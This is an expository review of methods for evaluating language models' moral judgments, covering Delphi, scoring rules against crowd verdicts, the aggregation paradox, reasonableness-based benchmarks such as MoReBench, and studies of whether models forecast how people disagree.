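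The wording of Delphi's best-known result changed between versions of the paper. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" in 92.8% of new cases. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues wrote that its predictions match crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time. The second wording is better because it specifies whose judgments Delphi matches.

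Even the second wording seems to overstate the result. The 92.8% equals the average of two scores in the earlier paper, 91.2% for free-form answers and 94.3% for yes-or-no answers. In both tests, three crowd workers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. On a divisive question, workers could find two opposite answers plausible. The earlier paper also compared Delphi's classifications directly with the labels. On free-form questions, Delphi matched 80.4% of the labels when the options were good, bad and discretionary (a matter of personal choice), and 93.5% when the researchers merged "good" with "discretionary".

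In the later paper, Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments, not to prescribe a "moral truth". They also accept that a model trained on a crowd can absorb the crowd's prejudices. Their remedy again comes from Rawls, who later argued that moral theory should work "from both ends". This method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, uses common judgments and principles to correct each other.

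Jiang and colleagues built a trial version of this idea, a hybrid system that breaks a situation into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole. It then adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and chooses the final answer that conflicts least with the rest. The hybrid did 3.7% better than Delphi alone on provocative questions from the public demo and 2.0% worse on the original crowd judgments.

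A test that scored only agreement with the original crowd would therefore rank the hybrid below plain Delphi. Jiang and colleagues consider this loss of agreement acceptable, and so concede much of their critics' point that something other than opinion must sometimes overrule opinion. Their reply doesn't settle who should choose the rules. The later paper still cites the lower scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a sign of their "limited inherent moral sense", although the test measured how well the models predicted the judgments of American crowd workers.

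### One scoring rule and two questions

When moral judgments are scored, a single number can't represent both the share of people who approve of a practice and the probability that it is acceptable. Suppose 80% of a population approve of a practice, and a forecaster is 95% sure it is wrong. She can honestly forecast an approval share of 0.80 and give a credence of 0.05 that the practice is morally acceptable.

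If a researcher scores her answer q against the verdicts of randomly chosen people, her expected Brier score is

(q − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2.

Reporting 0.80 gives 0.16. Reporting 0.05 gives 0.5625 + 0.16, or about 0.72, which is more than four times worse. The gap is larger under the logarithmic score, which is 0.50 for the first answer and 2.41 for the second.

If an answer key revealed whether the practice was acceptable, the forecaster would expect a score of (q − 0.05)² + 0.05 × 0.95, because she thinks there is a 5% chance that the key would mark it as acceptable.

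| Figure she reports | Expected score against people's verdicts | Score she would expect against a moral answer key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.05 |

The Brier score works properly in both columns. It rewards an honest answer to the question that the outcomes settle and penalises an honest answer to the other question. Researchers have people's verdicts but no set of known correct moral answers, so they can run only the test in the first column.

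The effect is largest for a lone dissenter who is right. If the practice is wrong and she reports 0% because she is certain of it, her expected score against people's verdicts is 0.80, while someone who has never thought about the practice and reports 50% scores 0.25.

This matters most when developers use such a score for training. Suppose a developer asks a model "Is this practice acceptable?" and rewards it according to the Brier score against people's votes. The reward will push the model's answer from 0.05 towards 0.80. The developer couldn't tell from the score whether the model had changed its moral view or had learned to report popular opinion when asked moral questions. Asking "What share of this population would call the practice acceptable?" avoids the problem, because the question then matches the outcomes that determine the reward.

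### A majority that reversed

Opinion on interracial marriage in the United States shows how far agreement with people can be from moral correctness. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval of marriages between Black and White people rose from 4% of Americans in 1958 to 94% in 2021. The table shows how two fixed answers would have scored against randomly chosen adults during that period. Lower scores are better, and anyone who didn't approve counts as a "no".

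| Year | Share who approved | Brier score for answering 4% | Brier score for answering 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| 1968 | 20% | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1997 | 64% | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 2013 | 87% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 2021 | 94% | 0.87 | 0.06 |

Someone who answered in 1958 that she was 94% sure these marriages were acceptable would have received a terrible score. The same answer would have received the best possible score in 2021, although neither her reasons nor the marriages had changed.

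If the moral status of these marriages was the same in both years, at least one of the two majorities was wrong, and few readers today will doubt that the 1958 majority was. However, Gallup asked whether people approved, which isn't quite the same as asking whether the marriages were morally acceptable. Some parents in 1958 may have disapproved because they feared how others would treat the couple, but this is unlikely to explain a shift of 90 percentage points.

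The national figures also combined groups with different views. In 1968, 17% of White adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 56% of non-White adults. The Supreme Court had legalised it nationwide a year earlier, when most Americans still opposed it. A system that followed a national vote in 1968 would have sided with the opponents, unless the law overrode the vote.

A model trained on today's verdicts could repeat widely shared errors. Talat and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in a later one. However, hindsight makes this example unusually clear. Many unpopular moral views never gain wide acceptance, and some don't deserve to. The reversal shows that a large majority can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

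### If there are no moral facts

A moral anti-realist might reply that this complaint assumes there are moral facts that opinion could miss, and that no such facts exist. Survey data would then be the closest thing to a measure of ethical behaviour, because there would be only social acceptability to measure.

LaCroix replies that this is true but "beside the point". Researchers often present their results as facts about ethics when they have measured facts about society. An anti-realist has as much reason as anyone to want the measurement described accurately.

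LaCroix may concede too much. The anti-realist views that LaCroix and Luccioni describe mostly leave room for a majority to be mistaken, or at least for a dissenter to reject its view without misreading the polls:

- Emotivists hold that moral claims express the speaker's attitudes. A woman who calls a practice wrong is expressing her own disapproval and not reporting her neighbours' views, so she can consistently condemn something that 96% of them accept.
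- Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false, because there are no objective moral values. They therefore think that the majority is mistaken about every moral claim it accepts, including any claim that the majority is always right.
- Others hold that morality depends on social conventions. This comes closest to the anti-realist reply, but a convention is different from a poll result. A society with a convention against cruelty might approve of a farming practice because most people don't know how much the animals suffer. By the society's own standard, the majority would be wrong.

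The reply works only for someone who defines "right" as whatever most of a group currently approves of. On that definition, interracial marriage was wrong in the United States in 1958 and became acceptable in the 1990s, when approval first passed 50%, and people who defended it earlier were mistaken until enough others agreed with them. This position is consistent, but few people who admire those early defenders could accept it. It also requires a rule for choosing the group, because in 1968 the answers for White and non-White Americans would have been opposite.

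Anti-realism also weakens the case for calling the result a moral score. If there is no moral truth, a model can't be 90% accurate about it, so a score of 90% can only mean agreement with the people who supplied the answers.

### Whether models keep the questions apart

A model that handles both questions well has to notice which one a user is asking. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. They wrote 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice, each with two candidates who had identical qualifications but different demographic characteristics, such as race, sex or class. They asked six models who was likely to get the better outcome, a descriptive question, and who should get it, a normative one.

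They took equal treatment as the target for the normative question, but acknowledged that some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged candidate. Their measure of separation is the share of "should" questions on which a model treated the candidates equally, minus the same share for "likely" questions. The score is near 1 for a model that predicts discrimination but doesn't recommend it, and near 0 for a model that answers both questions the same way.

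| Model | Average separation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally on 79% of the "should" questions and about 24% of the "likely" ones. Three other models, GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-32B, distinguished between the two kinds of question in some areas but not in others. GPT-5.5 almost never predicted that one candidate would do better, even though discrimination in these areas is well documented. It seemed to answer questions about how the world is as if they were about how the world should be, which is the reverse of the error that worries LaCroix. Bhargava and colleagues note that declining to predict may sometimes be reasonable caution.

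The scores depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In a simplified prompt, removing one cue such as "should" or "likely" shifted a model's average by up to 0.46 and changed the ranking. In hiring and housing, the normative prompt also told the model to select one candidate, which discouraged equal treatment. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose to 0.02. The study didn't include the newest models.

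These scenarios concern discrimination between two people, so they are only indirect evidence about moral questions that divide the public. The measure also ignores whether a model's predictions are accurate. A model could score highly by always answering the two questions differently, and still be badly wrong about how people divide.

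## The view that models should be scored on reasons and reasonableness

Two sensible people can disagree about the millionaire's silence and both have good reasons. Scoring with an answer key marks one of them wrong, and comparing percentages leaves out the reasons altogether. Some philosophers would instead score a model's moral views much as people judge one another's, by asking whether a sensible person could hold them and what reasons support them.

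Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) make a detailed case for this approach in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that reported evaluations of language models' moral abilities. Researchers scored verdicts in all but one of the papers. They compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels or experts' judgments, in 52 papers (75%), but considered whether the verdicts were reasonable in only ten (15%). They asked models to justify their verdicts in about half of the papers and evaluated the quality of the reasoning in 39%.

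### Four marks of a reasonable agent

Snoswell and colleagues start from an idea in John Rawls's later work, that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about many moral questions. We don't usually require our neighbours to share our moral views, but we do expect them to be reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues propose holding models to the same standard, and describe a reasonable agent as one that has four properties:

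1. Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range.
2. It can justify them with adequate reasons.
3. It is consistent across morally similar situations.
4. Its mistakes are reasonable ones.

A model could pass whether it calls the millionaire's silence acceptable or unacceptable. But it would fail on consistency if it excused a silent husband and condemned a silent wife in otherwise identical cases, even though each verdict is defensible. Treating the silence as theft would be an unreasonable mistake, while assuming that the couple is unmarried when the story doesn't say so might be a reasonable one.

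The argument for these properties is that they let people cooperate without agreeing. If an adviser keeps to the reasons it gives, people can predict how it will judge a new case. If its mistakes are understandable, people can take precautions against them.

Checking the range of verdicts isn't enough. On a 70/30 case both verdicts would probably pass, so a model that tossed a coin would too. On contested cases, most of the information about a model has to come from its reasons and consistency, which are harder to score. None of the 69 papers investigated whether models' justifications were the real basis of their verdicts. The acceptable range has also had little attention. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers on reasonable verdicts but later describe this property as "still untouched".

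### When majorities contradict themselves

Snoswell and colleagues also argue that researchers can't build a sound answer key by adding up people's judgments. They cite a 2002 paper by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who showed that a group of consistent people can have inconsistent majority views.

Suppose three people discuss the millionaire. They all accept that the silence is wrong if two claims are both true, and not wrong otherwise. The first claim is that partners should tell each other anything that affects their future together. The second is that this money affects the couple's future.

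| | Partners should share what affects their future | The money affects their future | The silence is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Two of the three accept each claim, and the claims together imply that the silence is wrong, yet two of the three deny that it is wrong. A researcher who polls the group on the two claims and works out the conclusion will record "wrong" in the answer key, while one who polls it on the conclusion will record "not wrong". The votes give no basis for choosing between these methods. List and Pettit proved that no method that treats all voters alike and all claims alike can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments for every combination of consistent views the voters might hold.

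Snoswell and colleagues say that such contradictions are highly probable, but how probable they are depends on how people's views are distributed. If the four consistent combinations of answers are equally common, three randomly chosen people will produce the contradiction about 9% of the time. In a large group, ordinary opinions can produce it. If 60% of people accept each claim, and accepting one is independent of accepting the other, only 36% accept both. Each claim then has majority support, but most people reject the conclusion.

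The contradiction is a serious problem for an agent that adopts the majority's view on every question, because the agent could not explain itself if asked. It would tell the millionaire that partners should share what affects their future, that the money does affect it, and that there is nothing wrong with keeping quiet.

A model that forecasts opinion avoids this problem because it doesn't have to accept the claims itself. It predicts that two thirds of the group accept each claim and one third think the silence is wrong. All three predictions are true, and together they get the best possible score under any proper scoring rule.

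However, if a model answered the three questions separately, using the group's shares as its probabilities, its answers would contradict one another 48% of the time. It could avoid this by sampling one person's complete set of views for each conversation, but a model can match the percentages on each question without doing so.

### Moral performance and moral competence

A model can give acceptable verdicts for bad reasons, or for no reason at all. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test for this. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the paper's central distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter is a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham,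 where one of the paper's co-authors teaches.

The distinction matters most in unfamiliar cases. Language models are trained on much of what people have written about famous moral problems, so a good answer to the trolley problem may repeat that commentary without showing how the model would handle a new problem. The press report *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives the paper's name for this difficulty, the "facsimile problem".

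Haas and colleagues propose testing models on cases they are unlikely to have seen, then changing the details to see whether the models change their verdicts only when they should. Some changes should alter the verdict. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, for example, but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. Other changes should make no difference, such as whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. Researchers need both kinds of change, because a model that always gave the same verdict would do perfectly on the irrelevant changes.

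They also recommend repeating each case with different wording and answer formats, and developing separate tests for different cultures. Joshua May, the Alabama co-author, does not believe current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar 2026) distinguishes the ability to recognise which actions moral reasons support from the disposition to take those actions. A model might be good at one and bad at the other. The studies below test what models write about moral cases, so they provide evidence about recognition but don't establish how the same models would behave as agents.

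### Similar verdicts with different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasons that people and models gave for their verdicts. The study used 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used dataset of moral judgments, taking 100 from each of its five parts. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item, and seven models annotated the same items under the same rules. For three parts of the dataset, the annotators also picked their reasons from a fixed list. For example, when they judged an everyday act wrong, they could choose one or more of ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

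Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did well by the usual measure, each matching the majority verdict on 88% or 89% of items. Their reasons matched people's less often. Where annotators could choose several principles, the researchers measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one annotator picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, the overlap is one third. For questions with a single choice, the table gives the rate of agreement.

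| Type of reason | Between people | Between the three leading models | Between people and all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs (overlap) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles in cases about duties (overlap) | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Main assessment of an excuse (agreement) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Reason about what someone deserves (agreement) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

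On everyday wrongs, a person's reasons overlapped with a model's only slightly less than with another person's, so the low overlap between people and models is less serious than it looks. The leading models resembled each other far more than people did, giving similar reasons as well as similar advice.

The clearest systematic difference between people and models concerned excuses. In one item, someone is asked whether they are supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and replies that they don't have to because they stole the car. All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across all items about excuses, people's most common choice was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

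Stealing a car, as in the toll-booth case, really is wrong. But several models gave the same classification to someone who said they needn't walk the dog soon because they had walked him yesterday, which is a poor excuse but hardly a moral outrage. Machidon and colleagues worry that a model which reacts to how bad a situation sounds, and overlooks how an excuse bears on a duty, could go wrong in new cases where the two would lead to different judgments. They didn't test this prediction.

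Five annotators with a broadly Central European background can't represent people in general, and with so few, one annotator's habits could noticeably shift the totals. The study also compares the reasons that people and models state, which may not be what produced their verdicts.

### Verdicts that change with the telling

Consistency is easier to test than the quality of reasons, because a researcher can change how a story is told and see whether the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* does this with stories from the Reddit forum. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each story in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of these versions and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

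Trivial edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is no more than chance would produce, since the models gave a different verdict about 8.3% of the time when they reran the original story. Changes in point of view had about three times the effect. Well over half of all the changes in verdict reversed whether the poster was to blame, which is the question posters care about most.

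Verdicts also depended on the format of the question. In one test, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts on average. It changed 39% for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model when the researchers repeated a question. A model can therefore score high on repeatability and still be very sensitive to format. When the researchers removed the instructions, the share of replies that blamed only the poster fell from 38% to 9%. The 9% figure is rough because a model had to sort free-form advice into categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

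Some changes in verdict may be justified. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which has given her severe anxiety before. Most of the models initially blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models blamed him, and one called him "paternalistic". His confidence might be a small piece of evidence about how he treats her, so changing the verdict isn't clearly a mistake. Moving the instructions to another part of the prompt gives no such evidence.

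Verdicts that blamed nobody were the least stable, changing in 54% of the rewritten stories, while verdicts that blamed only the other party changed in 9%. Reasonable people probably disagree about many of the unstable cases, so either verdict might fall within an acceptable range. The fault is that the narrator's grammar or the layout of the prompt determines which verdict the model gives, and a test that looked at only one verdict per story would not detect this.

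Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the different formats. The study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether people would have been more consistent, and it didn't include the newest models.

Lazar describes another test of consistency. He and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered by how good or bad it would be. They asked models to choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should choose an outcome more often as it gets better. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model that had learned only to predict text. Lazar thinks coherence is what current models most need to demonstrate, because they can easily justify either side of a single case.

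### Finding what matters in a noisy case

Most moral tests use short stories that contain little except the morally important facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. The forum post about the millionaire already presents the secret as the issue. An assistant that manages someone's email would have to notice the secret among flight bookings and invoices.

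*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to test this ability. The researchers asked six models, ordinary people and professional philosophers to identify the relevant features of a case, explain why they mattered and reach a conclusion. Judges then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard cases, but several did significantly worse than people when the researchers buried the important features among irrelevant details. The study used only twelve cases, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect on the results.

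A follow-up study, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), reached a more favourable conclusion. The study used GPT-5.4 to generate 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each, before and after adding one of several distractions, such as irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an old chat history. Software then compared the meaning of the two lists. The number of features often changed, but for all eight models the content stayed similar enough to pass a threshold the researchers had set.

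This method needs no answer key or human judges, so it is easy to repeat. However, it measures only stability, and a model can be consistently wrong. If a model omits the partner's interests in both versions of the millionaire's story, its two lists will still match perfectly. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models start from good lists. The software's similarity measure might also miss the loss of one decisive feature from a long list.

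A model could also name the same features and still change its verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes tests in which models read a short, unrelated passage before judging a case. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, report its main finding, that such passages could shift moral judgments by more than 30% even in cases with little ambiguity. Kilov and colleagues (2026) used the same emotional passages but scored the features that models listed, so the two results are compatible. Models may be good at identifying what matters and still be swayed by something else when they decide.

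### Scoring reasons with a rubric

Teachers often mark essays with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. Chiu et al. (2026), in *MoReBench*, applied this method to moral reasoning. Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria, or about 23 per scenario. In some scenarios the model advises a person, and in others it must decide what to do itself.

Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) explain the scoring in *MoReBench*, a summary for the company Scale AI. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Every criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Another language model checks whether the response meets each criterion and adds up the weights.

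A rubric for the millionaire might look like this. (The criteria are invented.)

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognises the partner's interest in knowing | +3 |
| Considers the millionaire's privacy | +2 |
| Considers why the millionaire has kept quiet | +2 |
| Suggests a way to raise the subject | +1 |
| Advises lying if the partner asks directly | −3 |

A response that meets the first three criteria earns 7 of the 8 positive points, or 88%. If it also advises lying, its score falls to 4 points, or 50%. None of these criteria requires a particular verdict on the silence, so two responses that reach opposite conclusions can both get full marks.

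The rubrics also show where a response falls short. According to Handoko and colleagues, models met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those about logical process, such as weighing one consideration against another. In one scenario, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, but cutting back its help might hurt them in a tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the danger to their learning but didn't weigh it against the tournament, while GPT-5-mini discussed the trade-off and proposed a compromise. A test that scored only the verdicts could have given both responses the same score.

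Zhu and Lazar dispute the conclusion that models reason poorly. They checked the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public scenarios against the benchmark's own instructions, under which a criterion should reflect what most good responses would include. By their count, 44% failed. Some called for a particular line of argument or combined several requirements. GPT-5.4 rewrote the failing criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and the researchers rescored the original responses.

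| Model | Score with original criteria | Score with rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

The same responses gained an average of 18.4 points, so the original scores depended on how the philosophers had worded their criteria. It is harder to say whether the higher scores are more accurate. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, finished within three points of the top, which could mean that small models reason well or that the rewritten test is too easy. Zhu and Lazar note that some of the philosophers' criteria required a response both to mention a consideration and to explain how it affected the conclusion. If the rewriting dropped such requirements, it removed part of what a test of reasoning should measure.

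Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had done. Rubrics by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. Llama 3.2 3B, another very small model, still covered 81%, even though its ordinary responses had scored only 54%. Listing relevant considerations seems much easier than using them in an argument.

None of these scores has a human baseline, because nobody asked philosophers to write ordinary responses and had them marked in the same way. A score of 70% might therefore be better or worse than an expert's. The judge is also imperfect; Handoko and colleagues report that it scored about 76% on a standard accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" decisions equally. Lazar also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts* and both studies of noisy cases, so much of the evidence for this view, and for optimism about current models, comes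 from one group of collaborators.

### Who sets the bounds

Someone still has to decide which verdicts are reasonable. Lazar counts an answer as reasonable if it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. Under this definition, scores again depend partly on popular opinion. In 1958, when only 4% of Americans approved of interracial marriage, a model that defended it with excellent reasons might still have failed.

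Snoswell and colleagues say that moral ground truth is generally out of reach "outside of extreme cases". But to mark a verdict as unreasonable, a researcher has to be confident that it is indefensible, however popular it is. The test therefore still needs an answer key, though a much shorter one that lists only the verdicts no reasonable person could hold. People who disagree about the millionaire could probably agree on most of that list. They would argue about which other verdicts belong on it, including verdicts on some of the most important moral disputes, such as how people may treat animals.

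The drawback of counting a wide range of moral views as reasonable is that some of them will be unpleasant. Lazar gives the example of a libertarian whose whole morality is a selfish principle of non-interference. He considers this view unpleasant but reasonable, and tolerable in an ordinary person. He is less sure it would be tolerable in an AI system far more powerful than any person. Even so, he would rather constrain such a system, and require it to justify its actions in terms that the people affected could not reasonably reject, than build it around one demanding account of moral truth.

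Another objection is that rubrics are also human opinions. Fifty-three philosophers, most of them from Western countries, decided what a good answer should mention and how much each point should count. The critics' argument about survey labels applies here too, because a high score shows agreement with these experts, not moral correctness. One advantage of a rubric over a bare label is that people can debate its criteria one at a time. Someone who thinks the millionaire's privacy deserves more weight can increase it and recalculate the score.

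Defenders of rubrics might add that people agree about which considerations matter even when they disagree about the verdict. Annotations collected by Machidon and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because their annotators agreed on 88% of verdicts but on only 63% of the main assessments of an excuse. A rubric might still win broad support, since picking the best description of an excuse is a stricter task than accepting that a consideration is relevant. Researchers could test this by asking people on both sides of a contested case to approve or reject each criterion.

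Opinion data could also help researchers judge which verdicts are reasonable. If 30% of readers condemn the millionaire's silence and can explain why, a researcher has good reason to hesitate before calling their verdict unreasonable. If nobody in a large and varied sample accepts an act, a model that accepts it deserves a closer look. Researchers would use the distribution of opinion to choose which verdicts to examine, then judge those verdicts by the reasons given for them.

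A fixed cutoff would work badly. A rule that excluded verdicts with less than 5% support would have excluded approval of interracial marriage in 1958, and it would admit a prejudice that half the population shares. Small samples would cause further errors. If 10% of a population holds a view, there is a 43% chance that none of eight randomly chosen people (the typical number for a Scruples story) will express it. With 100 people, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. For stories with only a few votes, an accurate opinion forecast could suggest which minority views the sample has missed.

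## Do models know how far people disagree?

A model that calls the millionaire's silence acceptable in every conversation might still predict correctly that 30 of 100 readers will object. This possibility matters both to researchers who want models to forecast opinion and to those who want a model's own answers to vary as people's do. The second group can cite results like those on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, where models' answers varied too little on divided cases. Models that answer this way may still know how people divide. Recent work suggests that how much they appear to know depends largely on how researchers ask.

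### Five ways to obtain a distribution

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) compared several ways of questioning models. It used 144 short moral scenarios, which 727 Americans rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral). The sample matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity. Half of the scenarios came from earlier psychology studies. The other half were rewordings of these that changed the meaning, such as by making the victim more vulnerable or the harm less intentional.

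They also used 38 questions about family and gender roles from the International Social Survey Programme, which polls representative samples of adults. The answers came from 32 countries.

The five methods were:

1. Repeated sampling: the model answers each question 500 times.
2. Stated shares: the model estimates, in a single reply, what share of people would choose each point on the scale.
3. Mean and spread: the model estimates people's average answer and the standard deviation, and the researchers draw a bell curve from the two numbers, cut off at the ends of the scale.
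4. Expanded summary: the model also estimates how lopsided the distribution is, how heavy its tails are and whether it has two peaks.
5. Hybrid: the researchers average the distributions from stated shares and from mean and spread.

For the moral scenarios, the repeated-sampling prompt asked the model how ethical the act was, while the stated-shares prompt asked how a sample of people would rate it. Comparing the two techniques therefore also compares the model's own verdicts with its predictions of other people's ratings.

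A bell curve can also fail to show that a population is divided. If half of the people rate an act −3 and the other half rate it +3, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. A model could estimate both numbers perfectly, but the resulting curve would put only about 10% of people at each of those two ratings and most of the rest in between, at ratings nobody gave.

Dillion and colleagues used both total variation distance and earth mover's distance. Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Earth mover's distance also counts how far along the scale those answers would have to move. If everyone rates an act −3 and a model predicts that everyone will choose −4, the total variation distance is 1, the maximum, but the earth mover's distance is one point. If the model predicts that everyone will choose +3, the total variation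 distance is still 1, but the earth mover's distance is six points.

### Own ratings and forecasts on the same scenarios

The models' own ratings closely followed average opinion. Across the 144 scenarios, the correlation with people's average rating ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, with GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B in between. A high correlation means that a model ranks acts much as people do, but its ratings can still be too extreme. Despite its higher correlation, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 1.00, compared with 0.57 for Qwen.

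Matching the spread of opinion was harder. The table gives the total variation distance for each model, and the last column gives the earth mover's distance averaged over the four models. Lower is better for both distances.

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 | Qwen-3-32B | Average earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Stated shares | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.32 |
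| Mean and spread | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Expanded summary | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Hybrid | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

Repeated sampling was the worst method for every model by total variation distance. GPT-5's forecast was twice as close to human opinion as the distribution of its own ratings. Stated shares did worse than repeated sampling for GPT-3.5 and Qwen by earth mover's distance. Some models seem to have trouble giving nine probabilities that add up to 1, and Qwen gave a usable set for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. Asking for just an average and a standard deviation worked better for GPT-3.5 and Qwen.

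Part of GPT-5's distance of 0.27 comes from noise in the human data. When Dillion and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings of a scenario differed by 0.23 points, which suggests that each scenario had about 90 ratings. With so few ratings, even a perfect forecast would be roughly 0.1 away from the recorded distribution, and the rest of GPT-5's distance is probably real error.

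The table doesn't include a forecaster who knows each scenario's average rating but assumes the same amount of disagreement every time. Such a forecaster might also have beaten repeated sampling by a wide margin. The table therefore shows that models can describe a realistic spread of opinion, but not how well they can tell a divisive scenario from one on which people agree.

### Opinion in 32 countries

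The survey is a fairer test of repeated sampling because Dillion and colleagues prompted each model to answer as one randomly selected participant, either from a named country or from the whole group of countries. They tested GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the total variation distance for the 36 questions with fixed answer options, with all countries combined.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
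|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Stated shares | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Mean and spread | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Expanded summary | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Demographic personas | not tested | 0.37 |

Repeated sampling again did worst, even though the model was now supposed to represent other people. This is probably because the best guess about any one person is the most popular answer. If 70% of readers accept the millionaire's silence, a model that makes its best guess about a randomly chosen reader will say "acceptable" every time, and 500 guesses will look like unanimous approval.

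GPT-4.1's stated shares were very close to the survey results. The survey organisation published the data in August 2025, after both models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised these results. However, this was the fifth survey in a series on the same subject, so the models may have learned from reports on earlier ones.

The models were less accurate about average opinion in particular countries. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama, far below the 0.93 to 0.97 on the American scenarios. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. The scenarios include acts that almost everyone condemns or admires, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Questions about family life cover a narrower range.

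Accuracy also varied between countries. GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.78 for Sweden, 0.34 for Japan and 0.32 for Greece. Llama's was 0.76 for India and 0.13 for Japan. GPT-4.1 had its smallest squared error on the United States, but Llama had its smallest on India and South Africa, so the models were not consistently most accurate on Western countries. A developer who wants to forecast opinion in Japan can't rely on a model's good result for Sweden, or on another model's good result for Japan.

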